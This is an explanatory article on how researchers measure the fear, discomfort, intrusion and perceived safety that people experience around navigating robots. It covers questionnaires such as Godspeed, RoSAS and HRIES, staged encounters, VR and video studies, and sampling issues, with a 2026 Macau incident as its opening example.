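# Measuring fear, intrusion and discomfort caused by robots navigating among people

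## Deciding which harm to measure

Robots now carry food along pavements, mop airport floors, guide visitors and patrol buildings where people are walking. Social robot navigation is the part of robotics concerned with moving a robot to its goal without making the experience of the people around it worse. Collisions are comparatively easy to count, but fright, unease and a blocked path leave no physical mark, so researchers measure them with questionnaires, staged encounters, bodily signals, recordings of how people walk, and numbers calculated from the robot's path. These methods measure different things, so researchers have to decide which harm they want to measure before they choose a method.

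At about nine in the evening of 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies was out in the Patane neighbourhood of Macau, looking at her phone, when she realised that a humanoid robot was behind her. The robot did not touch her and she was not injured, but she felt ill and needed hospital treatment, according to the police statement in *Macau* (2026), a report from the Portuguese news agency Lusa. She shouted at the robot, "You're making my heart race!", according to a Macau Post account cited in CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026). An employee of a tutoring centre was operating the robot and said he was testing it before using it in promotions, so navigation software may not have been to blame. If the outing had been scored by its number of collisions, it would have received the best possible score, zero.

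### Four harms that come apart

The woman in Macau was a bystander, someone who meets a robot without having chosen to use it. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), a video study of cleaning robots at a European airport, also uses the phrase "incidentally co-present persons". The woman felt fear, which here means a response to a perceived threat, whether or not the threat is real. It includes sudden fright. A shopper who rounds the end of an aisle and jumps at the sight of a shelf-scanning robot has felt fear, even if she laughs about it a second later.

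Discomfort is an unpleasant feeling, from mild unease to stress, caused by a robot's presence or movement. For example, a traveller on a bench may want a floor scrubber to go away when it cleans around her suitcase for the third time, even though she isn't afraid of it.

Intrusion, unlike fear and discomfort, is an event. A robot intrudes when it enters a person's space, path, attention or privacy uninvited, whether or not the person feels anything. If a distracted man swerves around a delivery robot, it has intruded on him, though he might not remember it if a researcher asked a minute later.

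Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a robot, which can differ from the actual risk of injury. A nurse may keep to the far wall whenever the hospital's robotic supply cart passes because she is sure it will run over her foot one day, even though it brakes reliably and has never touched anyone. Her perceived safety is low, and it stays low between encounters, when she feels no fear.

The literature does not always separate these harms. *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of dominant and submissive appearances in four-legged robots, uses a definition from Bartneck and colleagues in which perceived safety covers both how much danger a user perceives and how comfortable the user feels. A single score then combines the two. A robot that blocks the queue for coffee can be irritating but harmless, yet its safety score drops under this definition, and an engineer who reads the score may respond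 by fitting a softer bumper. The definition also refers only to users, so it leaves out people who are not using the robot, such as the woman in Macau.

### What a distance rule misses

Roboticists usually start with distance, using figures from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who coined the word proxemics for the study of how people use space. *The Hidden Dimension* (Hall, 1966) describes four zones around a person: intimate, out to 18 inches (0.45 m); personal, out to 4 feet (1.2 m); social, out to 12 feet (about 3.6 m); and public beyond that. Hall based the zones on observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern United States, and warned that they did not represent even American behaviour in general. Experiments are needed to determine whether they suit robots.

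A robot that stays 1.2 metres from everyone can still frighten somebody, because a distance rule doesn't cover the direction it comes from, how suddenly it appears or what it looks like. Mok, in *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau*, writes that the robot "abruptly appeared behind her". The police statement that Lusa quotes gives no distance, and it is hard to see what distance would have settled the matter. Fear can also begin much further away. Some people would turn round and take the stairs if they saw a four-legged robot standing motionless at the end of an empty corridor, even at five metres, which is outside Hall's social zone. According to *Safe Spot*, familiarity, predictability and a sense of control also affect how people experience a robot, and measuring distance captures none of these.

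A robot can intrude on people without their noticing. Hall held that most of the distance-sensing process "occurs outside awareness", so a person may lean or drift away from an approaching robot without forming a view about it. Something similar happens when people adjust their paths. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) summarises a field study by Pelikan and colleagues in which bystanders stepped aside, changed pace or briefly gave way, and the robots got through. People do this for one another all day, so a questionnaire at the end of the street would probably record very little of it.

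What the robot intrudes on also matters, because each kind of intrusion needs its own evidence. The most familiar kind is intrusion on personal space, but a robot can also intrude on the space between people who are together. Brown and colleagues, who filmed six hours of airport cleaning, devote a third of their findings to robots' difficulty with groups and cite earlier research showing that pedestrians avoid walking between people who are walking together. A robot may keep its set distance from a parent and a child who are three metres apart and still intrude by driving between them.

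When a robot intrudes on a person's path, the person is delayed or has to detour. Brown and colleagues describe robots that stop suddenly, which makes the people nearby stop too, and then nobody knows whether to go or wait. These stops delay people, but a measure of collision avoidance would count them as successes.

It is harder to decide whether drawing people's attention counts as a harm. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* reported that a humanoid robot made pedestrians in Manhattan stop in October 2026. Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* describes a humanoid walking down a packed Fifth Avenue, drawing looks but crashing into no one. Many of the people who looked no doubt enjoyed it. The robot still distracted them without their having invited it, and that would matter more at a kerb than outside a shop window.

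Loss of privacy is the harm that shows least in people's behaviour. A robot with cameras can record a passer-by's face from well beyond any distance limit without the passer-by knowing. Measuring this harm requires finding out what the robot's sensors capture and what its owner keeps, because watching how people walk won't reveal it.

### What the field says it is aiming for

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, by Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, is the closest thing to an agreed statement of purpose. It grew out of a 2022 symposium and was published online in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. It defines a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own goals while modifying its behaviour so that the experience of the people and robots around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced". The paper then sets out eight principles. The first,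 safety, concerns damage to people, robots and surroundings. The second, comfort, is worded "Do Not Create Annoyance or Stress", and the paper's examples of what reduces comfort include excessive speed, jittery movement and cutting people off.

Francis and colleagues observe that safety also has a psychological side, and they tentatively suggest that the comfort principle might cover it. The Macau incident, a fright that ended in hospital, would then fall under the same heading as a mildly annoying wobble. That grouping is tolerable in a list of aims, but it would be a mistake in a score because a thousand smooth passes would outweigh the one fright.

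Because the definition refers to "experience", a robot that makes forty people an hour step off the kerb meets it, taken literally, as long as none of them minds. This is defensible if people who give way are turning the robots into ordinary members of the street, as *Animated Public Furniture* describes. But the paper also calls what they did "accommodation work", and the robot's owner gets the benefit of that work. Nor can everyone step aside easily, as a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement can't. Francis and colleagues' second wording, in which the robot achieves its goals "while enabling other agents to achieve theirs", seems a better guide here, because someone who has to wait for a doorway has lost a little time whether or not she is annoyed. In practice it is safest to count intrusions separately from any rating of discomfort, and to decide afterwards how much they matter.

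### Where the number comes from

Francis and colleagues sort measures partly by whether they come from people or from a computer. Researchers can question people during or after the encounter, or use sensors to read their reactions from signals such as heart rate or facial expression. Computed measures can be hand-crafted or learned. A hand-crafted measure is a formula that somebody devised, such as the closest distance between robot and person during a run. A hand-crafted measure calculated from recorded positions and speeds, without asking anyone, is a path measure. A learned score comes from a model that researchers train on human ratings and then apply to new robot behaviour.

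Francis and colleagues regard asking people and sensing their reactions as arguably the best way to measure success, but these methods are expensive and slow, and results from small studies vary widely and may not repeat. Their 2023 version adds that the more feedback a researcher requests, the more the requests disrupt the scene. Formulas avoid these problems, but they measure only geometry. In one-on-one trials with a mobile robot, *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) found moderate correlations between most of the movement variables and the comfort that volunteers reported, so geometry explains some of that comfort but leaves a good deal unexplained. Learned scores are a compromise between the two approaches, and in 2023 Francis and colleagues judged them not yet ready for adoption.

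A score can also belong to a single moment or to a whole run ("step-wise" and "task-wise" in the paper's terms). Planning software, which picks the robot's next movement, needs a score for each moment. A comparison between two navigation methods needs one for the run, and something gets lost on the way from the first to the second. Take an invented run of 200 seconds in which the robot stays three metres from the nearest person, except for two seconds at 0.3 metres:

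- The average distance is 2.97 metres, well out in Hall's social zone.
- The minimum distance is 0.3 metres, inside the intimate zone.
- The intrusion ratio, meaning the share of the run spent closer to a person than a set distance, is 1 per cent if the set distance is half a metre.

All of these are correct, so a manufacturer could report whichever makes its robot look best. Francis and colleagues make the general point that some moments of a run affect social performance more than others, which is a reason to distrust plain averages.

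Averages over people deserve the same distrust, because when the harm is fear, the outliers may be the main finding. The head of the Macau tutoring centre said that similar promotions in other areas had received positive feedback, CBS News reports. That may be true, and the average response of everyone who met the robots might well have been favourable even with the hospital visit included. The 2023 version recommends publishing the distribution of results alongside the average so that outliers stay visible.

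### Four things to write down first

Before choosing an instrument, researchers should write down whose experience they want to measure, which harm, over what period, and what decision the results will inform.

Which harm to measure depends partly on whose experience is being studied. Francis and colleagues note that a passer-by may care mainly about discomfort as the robot goes past, while someone waiting to take an object from it may want to know more about its movements. People's experience with robots also matters. Symposium participants described robots that had not collided with anyone on the development team but then collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way. A study that uses robotics students to represent the public may miss problems for the same reason.

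The note should include the name of one of the four harms and, for an intrusion, whether it is into space, path, attention or privacy. "Social acceptability" is too vague to use because nobody could tell afterwards what a low score meant.

The harm measured also depends on the period chosen. The fright in Macau took an instant, but the woman did not get home from hospital until early the next day, and a score for the robot's run would have stopped when the police led the robot away. Longer periods complicate measurement because people behave differently on their hundredth encounter than on their tenth. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, 2025) found in simulated rescue studies that participants who played the casualty felt less safe with repeated exposure.

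The decision that a measurement will inform determines how precise it needs to be and which errors matter most. A team tuning a planner can use a crude path measure that it can compute thousands of times a night. A city deciding whether to allow robots on its pavements needs to know about rare, severe reactions among people who never agreed to take part, which a laboratory average will not show. For the tutoring centre in Macau, the note might have read: "We will measure sudden fright among passers-by who have not seen the robot before, including older people, from the moment it comes into view until an hour after it has gone, to decide whether the operator may bring it up behind people."

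## Asking people how they felt

The simplest way to find out whether a robot frightened someone is to ask, and researchers mostly do so with ready-made questionnaires. A good questionnaire is reliable, meaning it gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and valid, meaning it measures what the researcher wants to measure. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid. For instance, people would rate a robot's size very consistently, but their ratings would be a poor measure of their fear.

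### Godspeed: three pairs of words

Bartneck and colleagues (2009) assembled five short questionnaires about robots under the name Godspeed. The series is now among the most used in the field and exists in 19 languages, according to Bartneck (2023), in *Godspeed Questionnaire Series*. The fifth questionnaire, on perceived safety, has three items. Under the instruction "Please rate your emotional state on these scales", respondents choose a number from 1 to 5 between two words:

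- anxious / relaxed
- agitated / calm
- quiescent / surprised

All three items concern the respondent's own state, so they come closer to measuring fear and discomfort than perceived safety, despite the scale's title. The nurse who keeps to the far wall when the supply cart passes could truthfully answer "relaxed" and "calm", because she has already got out of its way. The items also don't establish what caused the state. A traveller who is late for a flight is agitated before any robot appears. Surprise can also be pleasant. None of the items measures intrusion.

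Scoring needs care because the pairs run in different directions. In the 2009 paper, high numbers mean ease on the first two pairs and unease on the third. On Bartneck's official web page the second pair appears as calm / agitated, so high numbers mean unease on two of the three. Several researchers wrote in about negative correlations between the items, and Bartneck confirmed that some need reverse coding, which on a five-point scale means subtracting the answer from 6. On the web version, a frightened person who answers 1 (anxious), 5 (agitated) and 5 (surprised) gets a raw average of 3.7, while a perfectly relaxed person who answers 5, 1 and 1 gets 2.3. A researcher who forgets to reverse the items will conclude that the frightened person felt safer. A separate problem is that the Dutch version on the same page asks for an impression of the robot, so respondents could reasonably think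 they are rating whether the robot looks anxious.

The evidence behind the three pairs is thin. Kulić and Croft had earlier asked people watching an industrial robot arm to rate their anxiety, calm and surprise. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.91 for those ratings, above the usual minimum of 0.7. Bartneck and colleagues turned the ratings into word pairs and tried them on 16 people, who watched the arm make 12 movements at three speeds. Faster movements made people more anxious (a correlation of 0.53) and more surprised (0.70). The ratings therefore vary with speed, at least for a fixed arm, but the experiment did not test robots that move among people.

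Later results differ on whether the three items belong together. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, found acceptable consistency, with alphas of 0.82 and 0.71, among people who had just watched videos of robots. Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version*, found unacceptable consistency when they gave a translation to 185 young adults, and "quiescent" did not fit with any other item. However, these respondents were rating robots in general, not responding to an encounter with one. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives the whole series 23 per cent on a checklist of good practice in developing questionnaires. Researchers still use the three items in navigation studies. *Social Navigation for Tour-guide Robot* (2026), for example, uses them to test whether people find a guide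 robot safer when its planner takes social forces into account.

### RoSAS and HRIES: words for the robot

The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), from 2017, has 18 words, six of which measure discomfort: scary, strange, awkward, dangerous, awful and aggressive. Respondents rate how closely they associate each word with robots, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely). The original instruction refers to "the category robots" (HRI Scale Database, *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)*, 2024), so anyone studying an encounter has to replace that phrase with the particular robot.

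RoSAS sorts the words into warmth, competence and discomfort, based on factor analysis, a statistical check of which items people answer alike. But it never explicitly defines discomfort, and the six words mix threat (dangerous, aggressive) with oddness (strange, awkward), which an engineer would fix differently. Scores also change over time. When 85 of Oliveira and colleagues' respondents answered again after 15 weekdays, their two discomfort scores correlated at only 0.61.

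People may report discomfort before they interact with a robot. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of people operating robots remotely, discomfort fell significantly between a questionnaire before the first interaction and one straight after it. If researchers collect a score only afterwards, they can't tell how much of it reflects earlier impressions. Low scores also make improvements hard to detect. *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025) reports average discomfort of 1.70 and 1.65 for two kinds of exercise session on a scale of 1 to 7, which leaves little room for a better robot to score lower. These averages can't be compared directly with results on the original scale of 1 to 9, because a 3 is a third of the way up the shorter scale but a quarter of the way up the longer one.

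Spatola, Kühnlenz and Cheng (2021), in *Perception and evaluation in human-robot interaction*, wanted to separate oddness from threat, reasoning that a robot can unsettle people without threatening them. Their Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale (HRIES) has 16 words, four of which measure disturbance: creepy, scary, uncanny and weird. Respondents rate how closely each word fits the robot, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally).

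The researchers developed the scale over four studies. In the first, 360 people rated pictures of 20 robots on 37 candidate words, and the researchers used a factor analysis of the ratings to cut the list to 16. Another 235 people rated a small humanoid in a video, and 1,086 rated five more robots on a screen. In the fourth study, 81 students met a humanoid about a metre tall. Some talked with it while a hidden operator controlled it, and they gave it lower disturbance scores than those who only watched it make the same gestures. So disturbance depends on what a robot does as well as how it looks. But no robot in these studies moved across anyone's path, and a floor scrubber that keeps cutting people off would probably score close to 1 for "creepy" and "uncanny" even if it annoyed them a lot.

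### Does "scary" mean that someone was scared?

RoSAS and HRIES both have people describe the robot, and the researcher then infers how they felt. Bartneck and colleagues stated the assumption behind this, that a person who perceives a robot as dangerous will be tense. That must often be right, but a visitor can call a robot dog behind a glass wall scary while feeling fine, and a man who has nearly tripped over a cute little cleaning robot may be badly shaken without finding it scary.

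Molan and colleagues had 340 people each watch one of four videos of a robot with a person and answer as if they were that person. Ratings of their feelings, such as nervous and stressed, correlated at 0.79 with ratings of the robot as menacing, threatening or intimidating. The correlation is strong, but participants were imagining these feelings and may well have inferred them from their opinion of the robot.

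The finished Perceived Danger scale has 12 questions, three each on feelings, exposure to injury, how menacing the robot was and how alert the person was. It was better than Godspeed at predicting how people ranked three videos by danger or by safety. Some of that advantage is to be expected, since a question about injury is already close to a ranking of danger. The developers also ran a more useful test in person, in which a four-legged robot walked towards 21 people at 0.5 or 2 metres per second and dropped a screwdriver about a metre in front of them. Average scores on the six-point scale rose from 2.09 at the lower speed to 2.37 at the higher. The difference is small, but the participants knew about the safeguards, and the robot was never on course to hit them.

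### What people thought of robots beforehand

Attitude scales measure a person's attitude toward robots, not whether the delivery robot that just went by was considerate. The best known is the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot". The Japanese instructions in Bartneck's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (NARS) Translations* tell respondents to answer quickly, from first impressions.

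Researchers should therefore use these scales before an encounter. *A Matter of Height* (2025) used NARS to balance two groups of 22 people. One group met a robot 95 cm tall and the other met one 132 cm tall, and RoSAS was then used to measure their impressions. Without the balancing, the taller robot might have scored worse because more people who dislike robots had met it. The influence of prior attitudes varies. In Molan and colleagues' experiments, a different attitude measure correlated with perceived danger at between 0.19 and 0.55, so it accounted for at most about 30 per cent of the variation. Researchers should still not adjust the results until nervous people no longer count, because a robot on a public pavement will meet them too.

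### The same distance, five questions

People's answers to even a simple matter, such as whether a robot kept a suitable distance, depend on the question they are asked. Researchers showed this in mock hallways at two Bosch laboratories. They tested 40 people in Schwieberdingen, Germany, and 40, mostly Americans, in Palo Alto, California. Participants stood still while a robot moved at 0.6 metres per second. In some runs it came straight at them and stopped 0.5 to 1.1 metres away, and in others it passed to one side with a gap of 0.2 to 0.6 metres. Each type of run used five distances, in random order. The German group met a box-shaped transport robot about a metre tall. The Palo Alto group met Beam, a telepresence robot about 1.6 metres tall, whose screen was either blank or showed a live human face.

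After each run, participants rated from 1 to 5 their discomfort, how safe the situation seemed, whether the robot had moved as they expected, whether its movement was acceptable, and whether it had come too close. Correlations between the five ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.81. The ratings improved with distance, steeply at first and then more slowly. They differed significantly from one another at every distance, and the question with the least favorable ratings was not always the same.

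The choice of question also affected which robot did best. In the passing runs, the transport robot scored better than Beam with a face on whether it had come too close (by 0.49 of a standard deviation), but worse on safety (by 0.35 of a standard deviation). The transport robot also had the lowest comfort scores, although the robots did not differ significantly on comfort. Part of the reversal could be due to a difference between Germans and Americans. The answers to the closeness question were also worded differently, so a 4 on that question may not be equivalent to a 4 on another. A team that set its robot's passing distance at the point where the average answer reached 4 could still end up with a different distance for each question.

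The researchers proposed averaging all the items into one scale, which had an alpha of 0.72 to 0.89. This would make the scores steadier but hide the disagreement they had found. Someone who needs to know which harm a robot causes should ask several questions about each harm and average the answers for each harm separately.

### Why one question is rarely enough

Several questions are better than one because every answer contains some chance error. People misread a word, hesitate between 3 and 4, or get distracted. Averaging the answers to several questions about the same feeling partly cancels out these errors. If one question has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k equally good questions as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If each question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of six has a reliability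 of 0.86.

Asking about near-synonyms can make answers very consistent without making the scale any more valid. Molan and colleagues' first 22 questions had an alpha of 0.99, no doubt partly because "nervous", "anxious", "tense" and "worried" are hard to tell apart.

A single question is enough for something concrete, such as whether the person had to stop. Comparing answers to single questions on different topics can also be informative. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) compared four planners, and the one with the highest median comfort rating (4 out of 5, against 3 for the others) was also one of two that people found less smooth. Pandey had participants rate their safety for each of five parts of an encounter as well as overall, which helps show when problems started.

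### Two groups with the same average

Suppose a woman has just passed a delivery robot and fills in the discomfort part of RoSAS: scary 3, strange 6, awkward 5, dangerous 2, awful 1, aggressive 1. Her discomfort score is the average of the six ratings, 3.0. She found the robot odd and not very threatening, but her score would have been the same if she had rated it 6 for "scary" and 3 for "strange".

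Averaging over people loses more information. In an invented example, ten people rate each of two robots. For the first robot, five people score 2.5 and five score 3.5, so everyone is mildly uneasy. For the second, eight people score 1.5 and two score 9.0, the maximum on every word. Both robots average 3.0. The median is 3.0 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so anyone choosing by the median would prefer the robot that terrified two people.

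A published average alone doesn't show how much people's reactions differed. *Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (2026) gives a mean HRIES disturbance score of 3.6 for its robot, near the middle of the scale. Almost everyone could have felt slightly uneasy, or some people could have not minded the robot while others found it very disturbing.

Francis and colleagues' advice to publish the distribution therefore applies to questionnaires too. With twenty participants, researchers can print how many people got each score. In a larger study, they can show a histogram and give the share of people above a threshold fixed in advance, such as 7 on RoSAS, along with what those people said. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* uses violin plots, which show the spread of answers. Even a full distribution can mislead if the sample is small. If one person in fifty would panic,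 a study of twenty people has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them.

### Choosing a questionnaire, and where they run out

The choice of questionnaire should depend mostly on the harm under study. For fear or discomfort, questions about the person's own state are the closest fit. These include Godspeed's three pairs, correctly reversed, and the feelings part of the Perceived Danger scale, which its developers say can be used alone. The same scale's questions about injury suit perceived safety. RoSAS and HRIES are more useful to a designer choosing between two shells for a robot. It also matters whether the developers tried the questionnaire on moving robots, whether a tested translation exists, and how long it takes, since a passer-by might answer three questions but not eighteen.

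The HRI Scale Database rates how carefully developers built each instrument: 100 for Perceived Danger, 92 for HRIES, 85 for RoSAS and 69 for NARS. George Mason University's psychology department hosts the database, and two of the Perceived Danger scale's developers belong to that department. The ratings count steps in development, so HRIES's high rating doesn't show that its "uncanny" item is suitable for a floor scrubber.

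There are very few ways to ask people about intrusion. In an early experiment that Bartneck and colleagues describe, participants signalled discomfort with a handheld slider when a robot blocked their path, moved behind them or was on a collision course. Only 7 of the 28 participants gave reliable data, but all three situations are plausible sources of discomfort, and none of the questionnaires above has an item for any of them. The HRI Scale Database lists about fifty scales, on subjects including trust, workload and robots' rights, but none is devoted to being watched or having to give way.

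Researchers fill the gap by writing their own questions. *Look Further* (2026), a study of robots in residential buildings, includes the item "Disturbs me", but counts it as part of the rating for smoothness. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) gets closer with statements for particular encounters, such as "The robot obstructed my path" and, at a doorway, "The robot made room for me to enter or exit".

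Those statements still describe what the robot did. To find out who gave way, it is better to ask what the person did: "Did you slow down, stop or change direction because of the robot?" Researchers can then ask whether the person minded. For privacy, they could ask whether people thought the robot was recording them and whether that bothered them. The questions should refer to the encounter that has just happened, because Repiso, Garrell and Sanfeliu, in *Real-Life Experiment Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Collaborative Navigation Tasks*, found that generic questions made people without a robotics background lose focus on what they had just done. These new questions would need a trial run before anyone relied on them. The number who answer yes is best treated as a minimum, because people don't always notice that they have given way or that a robot has a camera.

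## Staging an encounter between a person and a robot

A questionnaire score means little unless the researcher knows what happened just before the person answered. In a staged encounter, the researcher knows this because they choose the robot, where it comes from and how fast it moves. They can also repeat the encounter with another robot or another person, which is nearly impossible on a busy pavement. The drawback is that someone who has signed a consent form and is waiting for a robot in a university corridor is in a very different position from the woman in Macau.

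### Setting up the encounter

The researcher first chooses a situation, and the simplest is head-on passing. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, the robot and a volunteer started about 30 metres apart in a hall 3.2 metres wide and moved towards each other. In a crossing, their paths meet at an angle and one has to go first. *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction* describes a hallway crossing in which the robot either sped up and cut across the person's path or waited for the person to pass. When a robot overtakes people or approaches from behind, they may hear it long before they see it, or notice nothing until it is close. Timing is critical at a blind corner, because the two may never surprise each other if the robot sets off a second late. Francis and colleagues mention restaurant staff who call out "corner" as they reach one,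 and a robot that did the same would be worth comparing with a silent one. Most of the studies below used head-on passing or a person standing still, so their results may not hold for a robot that comes up behind someone.

The robot behaviours being compared should differ in only one respect, which is hard to achieve. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) sent a driverless warehouse truck around standing factory workers on three paths, which they called aggressive, medium and calm. On the calm path, the truck left more room at the side and began to swerve earlier, so a worker who preferred it could have been responding to either difference.

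The person also needs something to do. In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) had people stand on a mark 3.7 metres from a humanoid household robot and say "stop" when its approach began to make them uncomfortable. This gives a precise distance, but people watch the robot far more closely than a shopper would. An errand is more realistic. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had participants walk between two campus buildings to guard computer servers while robots patrolled the rooms. The robot can also interrupt an errand, which lets the researcher time the delay.

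Instructions to participants can change the result. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment*, the researchers told volunteers to walk at their ease and treat the robot like a bicycle met on a pavement. This produced the mutual avoidance the researchers wanted, but the comparison also gave people a cue about how wary to be. Researchers should give every participant the same instructions and publish the wording.

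Ratings are best collected straight after each run, before people confuse one encounter with another. Even then, people may not remember when they felt worst. Howey and colleagues gave workers a trigger to squeeze whenever they felt threatened, and with the real truck they squeezed hardest as it began to swerve. An open question at the end helps to explain the scores. Some volunteers in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* reported more discomfort because the robot nearly stopped in front of them, which they took for hesitation. With only the poor ratings to go on, an engineer might have made the robot even more cautious.

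### Real robots, headsets and videos

A real robot makes noise, takes up room and could hurt somebody, and participants know it. Real encounters are also hard to repeat exactly. Virtual reality (VR) makes every run identical and removes the danger of a collision, but people may react differently to a virtual robot than to a real one.

Howey and colleagues had ten workers meet the truck both in reality and in a VR headset. On the aggressive path, the workers squeezed the trigger for an average of 6.4 seconds in VR and 3.8 seconds in reality. Across the three paths, their safety ratings were 0.7 points lower in VR on a five-point scale. Three workers said they felt less safe in VR even though they knew nothing could hit them. Dallas and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people similarly let a real robot come closer than a virtual one. Ten workers are too few to establish the size of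 the difference between VR and reality, but the aggressive path came out worst in both. VR therefore looks more useful for ranking behaviours than for deciding how much distance a real robot should keep from people.

Using video costs even less. *Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) showed 385 people online videos, filmed from a walker's viewpoint, of a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door. In one version the robot waited, and in another it turned its head towards the person and asked for help. Another 26 people then met the real robot at the same door. Ratings of the robot's social intelligence rose similarly in both settings when it asked for help, from 3.15 to 3.83 out of 5 online and from 3.43 to 3.95 in person.

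The researchers asked online viewers how far the person in the video had acted as they would have, and used the answers as a measure of willingness to help. The average for the silent robot was 3.37 out of 5, but only 1 of the 13 people who met it in person opened the door. Some people at the door also missed the head turn, which was hard to miss in the video. First-person video seems good enough for comparing impressions of a robot, but it is a poor guide to behaviour, and this study did not test whether it conveys fear.

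### The same path from above and from the ground

Developers often judge a robot's path from above, as an animation on a floor plan. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people on the ground would judge a path the same way. Twenty-four people, aged 27 on average, watched in a VR headset as a robot drove through two groups of three pedestrians who were walking towards each other. They saw the same drive from overhead, from the position of the pedestrian nearest the robot's path, and from the position of the furthest pedestrian in the group. The robot passed 0.95 metres from the nearest pedestrian and 2.53 metres from the furthest.

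The robot followed one of two paths. One came from a conventional planner. The other came from a planner that had learned by trial and error in simulation, and it changed lane earlier. In a third version, the robot took the learned path and nodded its head at the participant from about 2.5 metres away. Everyone saw all nine combinations. After each one they rated the robot from 1 to 7 on the four disturbance words in HRIES and on its four sociability words (warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly). These are the average scores:

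| Viewpoint | Path | Disturbance | Sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Conventional | 2.39 | 3.90 |
| Overhead | Learned | 2.31 | 3.99 |
| Overhead | Learned, with nod | 2.07 | 3.99 |
| Far pedestrian | Conventional | 2.29 | 3.96 |
| Far pedestrian | Learned | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| Far pedestrian | Learned, with nod | 2.47 | 4.71 |
| Near pedestrian | Conventional | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| Near pedestrian | Learned | 2.51 | 3.50 |
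| Near pedestrian | Learned, with nod | 2.91 | 4.48 |

People found the robot more disturbing from the near position than from overhead (by 0.45 standard deviations) or from the far position (by 0.48). Both differences were statistically significant. The overhead and far ratings differed by only 0.03.

People rated sociability 0.44 standard deviations lower from the near position than from the far one. Overhead ratings fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. From the near position, people also rated the learned path as more sociable than the conventional one (by 0.27), but they showed almost no such preference from overhead.

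The nod raised sociability by 0.66 standard deviations for the near pedestrian and 0.46 for the far one. The paper's text describes the second result as non-significant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.0465, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither test was corrected for multiple comparisons. The nod did not reduce disturbance, and from above it did not change the average sociability score. The robot also slowed to 60 per cent of its normal speed while nodding, which may explain part of the increase in sociability.

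These effects are moderate, and the average disturbance ratings were all below 3 out of 7, so most participants were probably no more than a little uneasy. There was no motor noise and nothing solid to bump into. Still, anyone who collects ratings from an overhead view should repeat some of them from the viewpoint of the person the robot passes most closely.

### Who turns up

People who dislike robots have little reason to volunteer to meet one. The 32 volunteers in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* rated their trust in mobile robots at an average of 3.84 out of 5 before they started. The ten participants in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment* were all young men who had answered a notice in a mechanical engineering department, and their average rating was 4.0. In *Safe Spot*, 14 of the 21 participants already had a positive attitude to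 the robot and 3 had a negative one. Howey and colleagues recruited workers instead of students, but these workers assembled or drove trucks for the company that made the vehicle.

Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, found the same pattern in the wider field when they reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human–robot interaction. Three quarters of the reported study locations were in Western countries. Of the 391 studies that gave participants' average age, 134 reported 24 or below. Thirty-five studies mentioned including robotics experts, and only six mentioned excluding them.

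This bias may not affect every score equally. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, negative attitudes to interacting with robots accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in sociability ratings and less than 1 per cent of the variation in disturbance ratings. A sample of enthusiasts might therefore raise sociability ratings more than it lowers disturbance ratings. But the study had only 24 participants, too few to rule out a moderate link with disturbance, so it is safer to recruit from the places where the robot will work and to record how many people refuse and why.

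### The second meeting is different

*Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* describes a novelty effect, in which people respond differently, and often more positively, to a robot because it is new to them. Strong reactions also tend to weaken with repetition, which is called habituation. In a study by Miller and colleagues, a robot approached each of 28 people twice in a row, and participants stopped it at an average of 0.35 metres the first time and 0.19 metres the second.

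Those averages leave out two people who still stopped the robot more than a metre away on the second approach, because the researchers treated them as statistical outliers. Removing outliers is common and may have suited a study of trust, but in a study of fear these two people would be the most useful to interview.

Combining groups into one average can also mask changes over repeated encounters. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort*, each volunteer met the robot five times at either 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second. Between the first and fifth passes, average comfort with the slower robot fell from 4.25 to 3.81 out of 5, while comfort with the faster one rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the combined average stayed flat, so the researchers found no evidence that people had adapted. With 16 people in each group, the convergence could be chance,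 but a study that used only the fifth pass would have found no difference between the two speeds.

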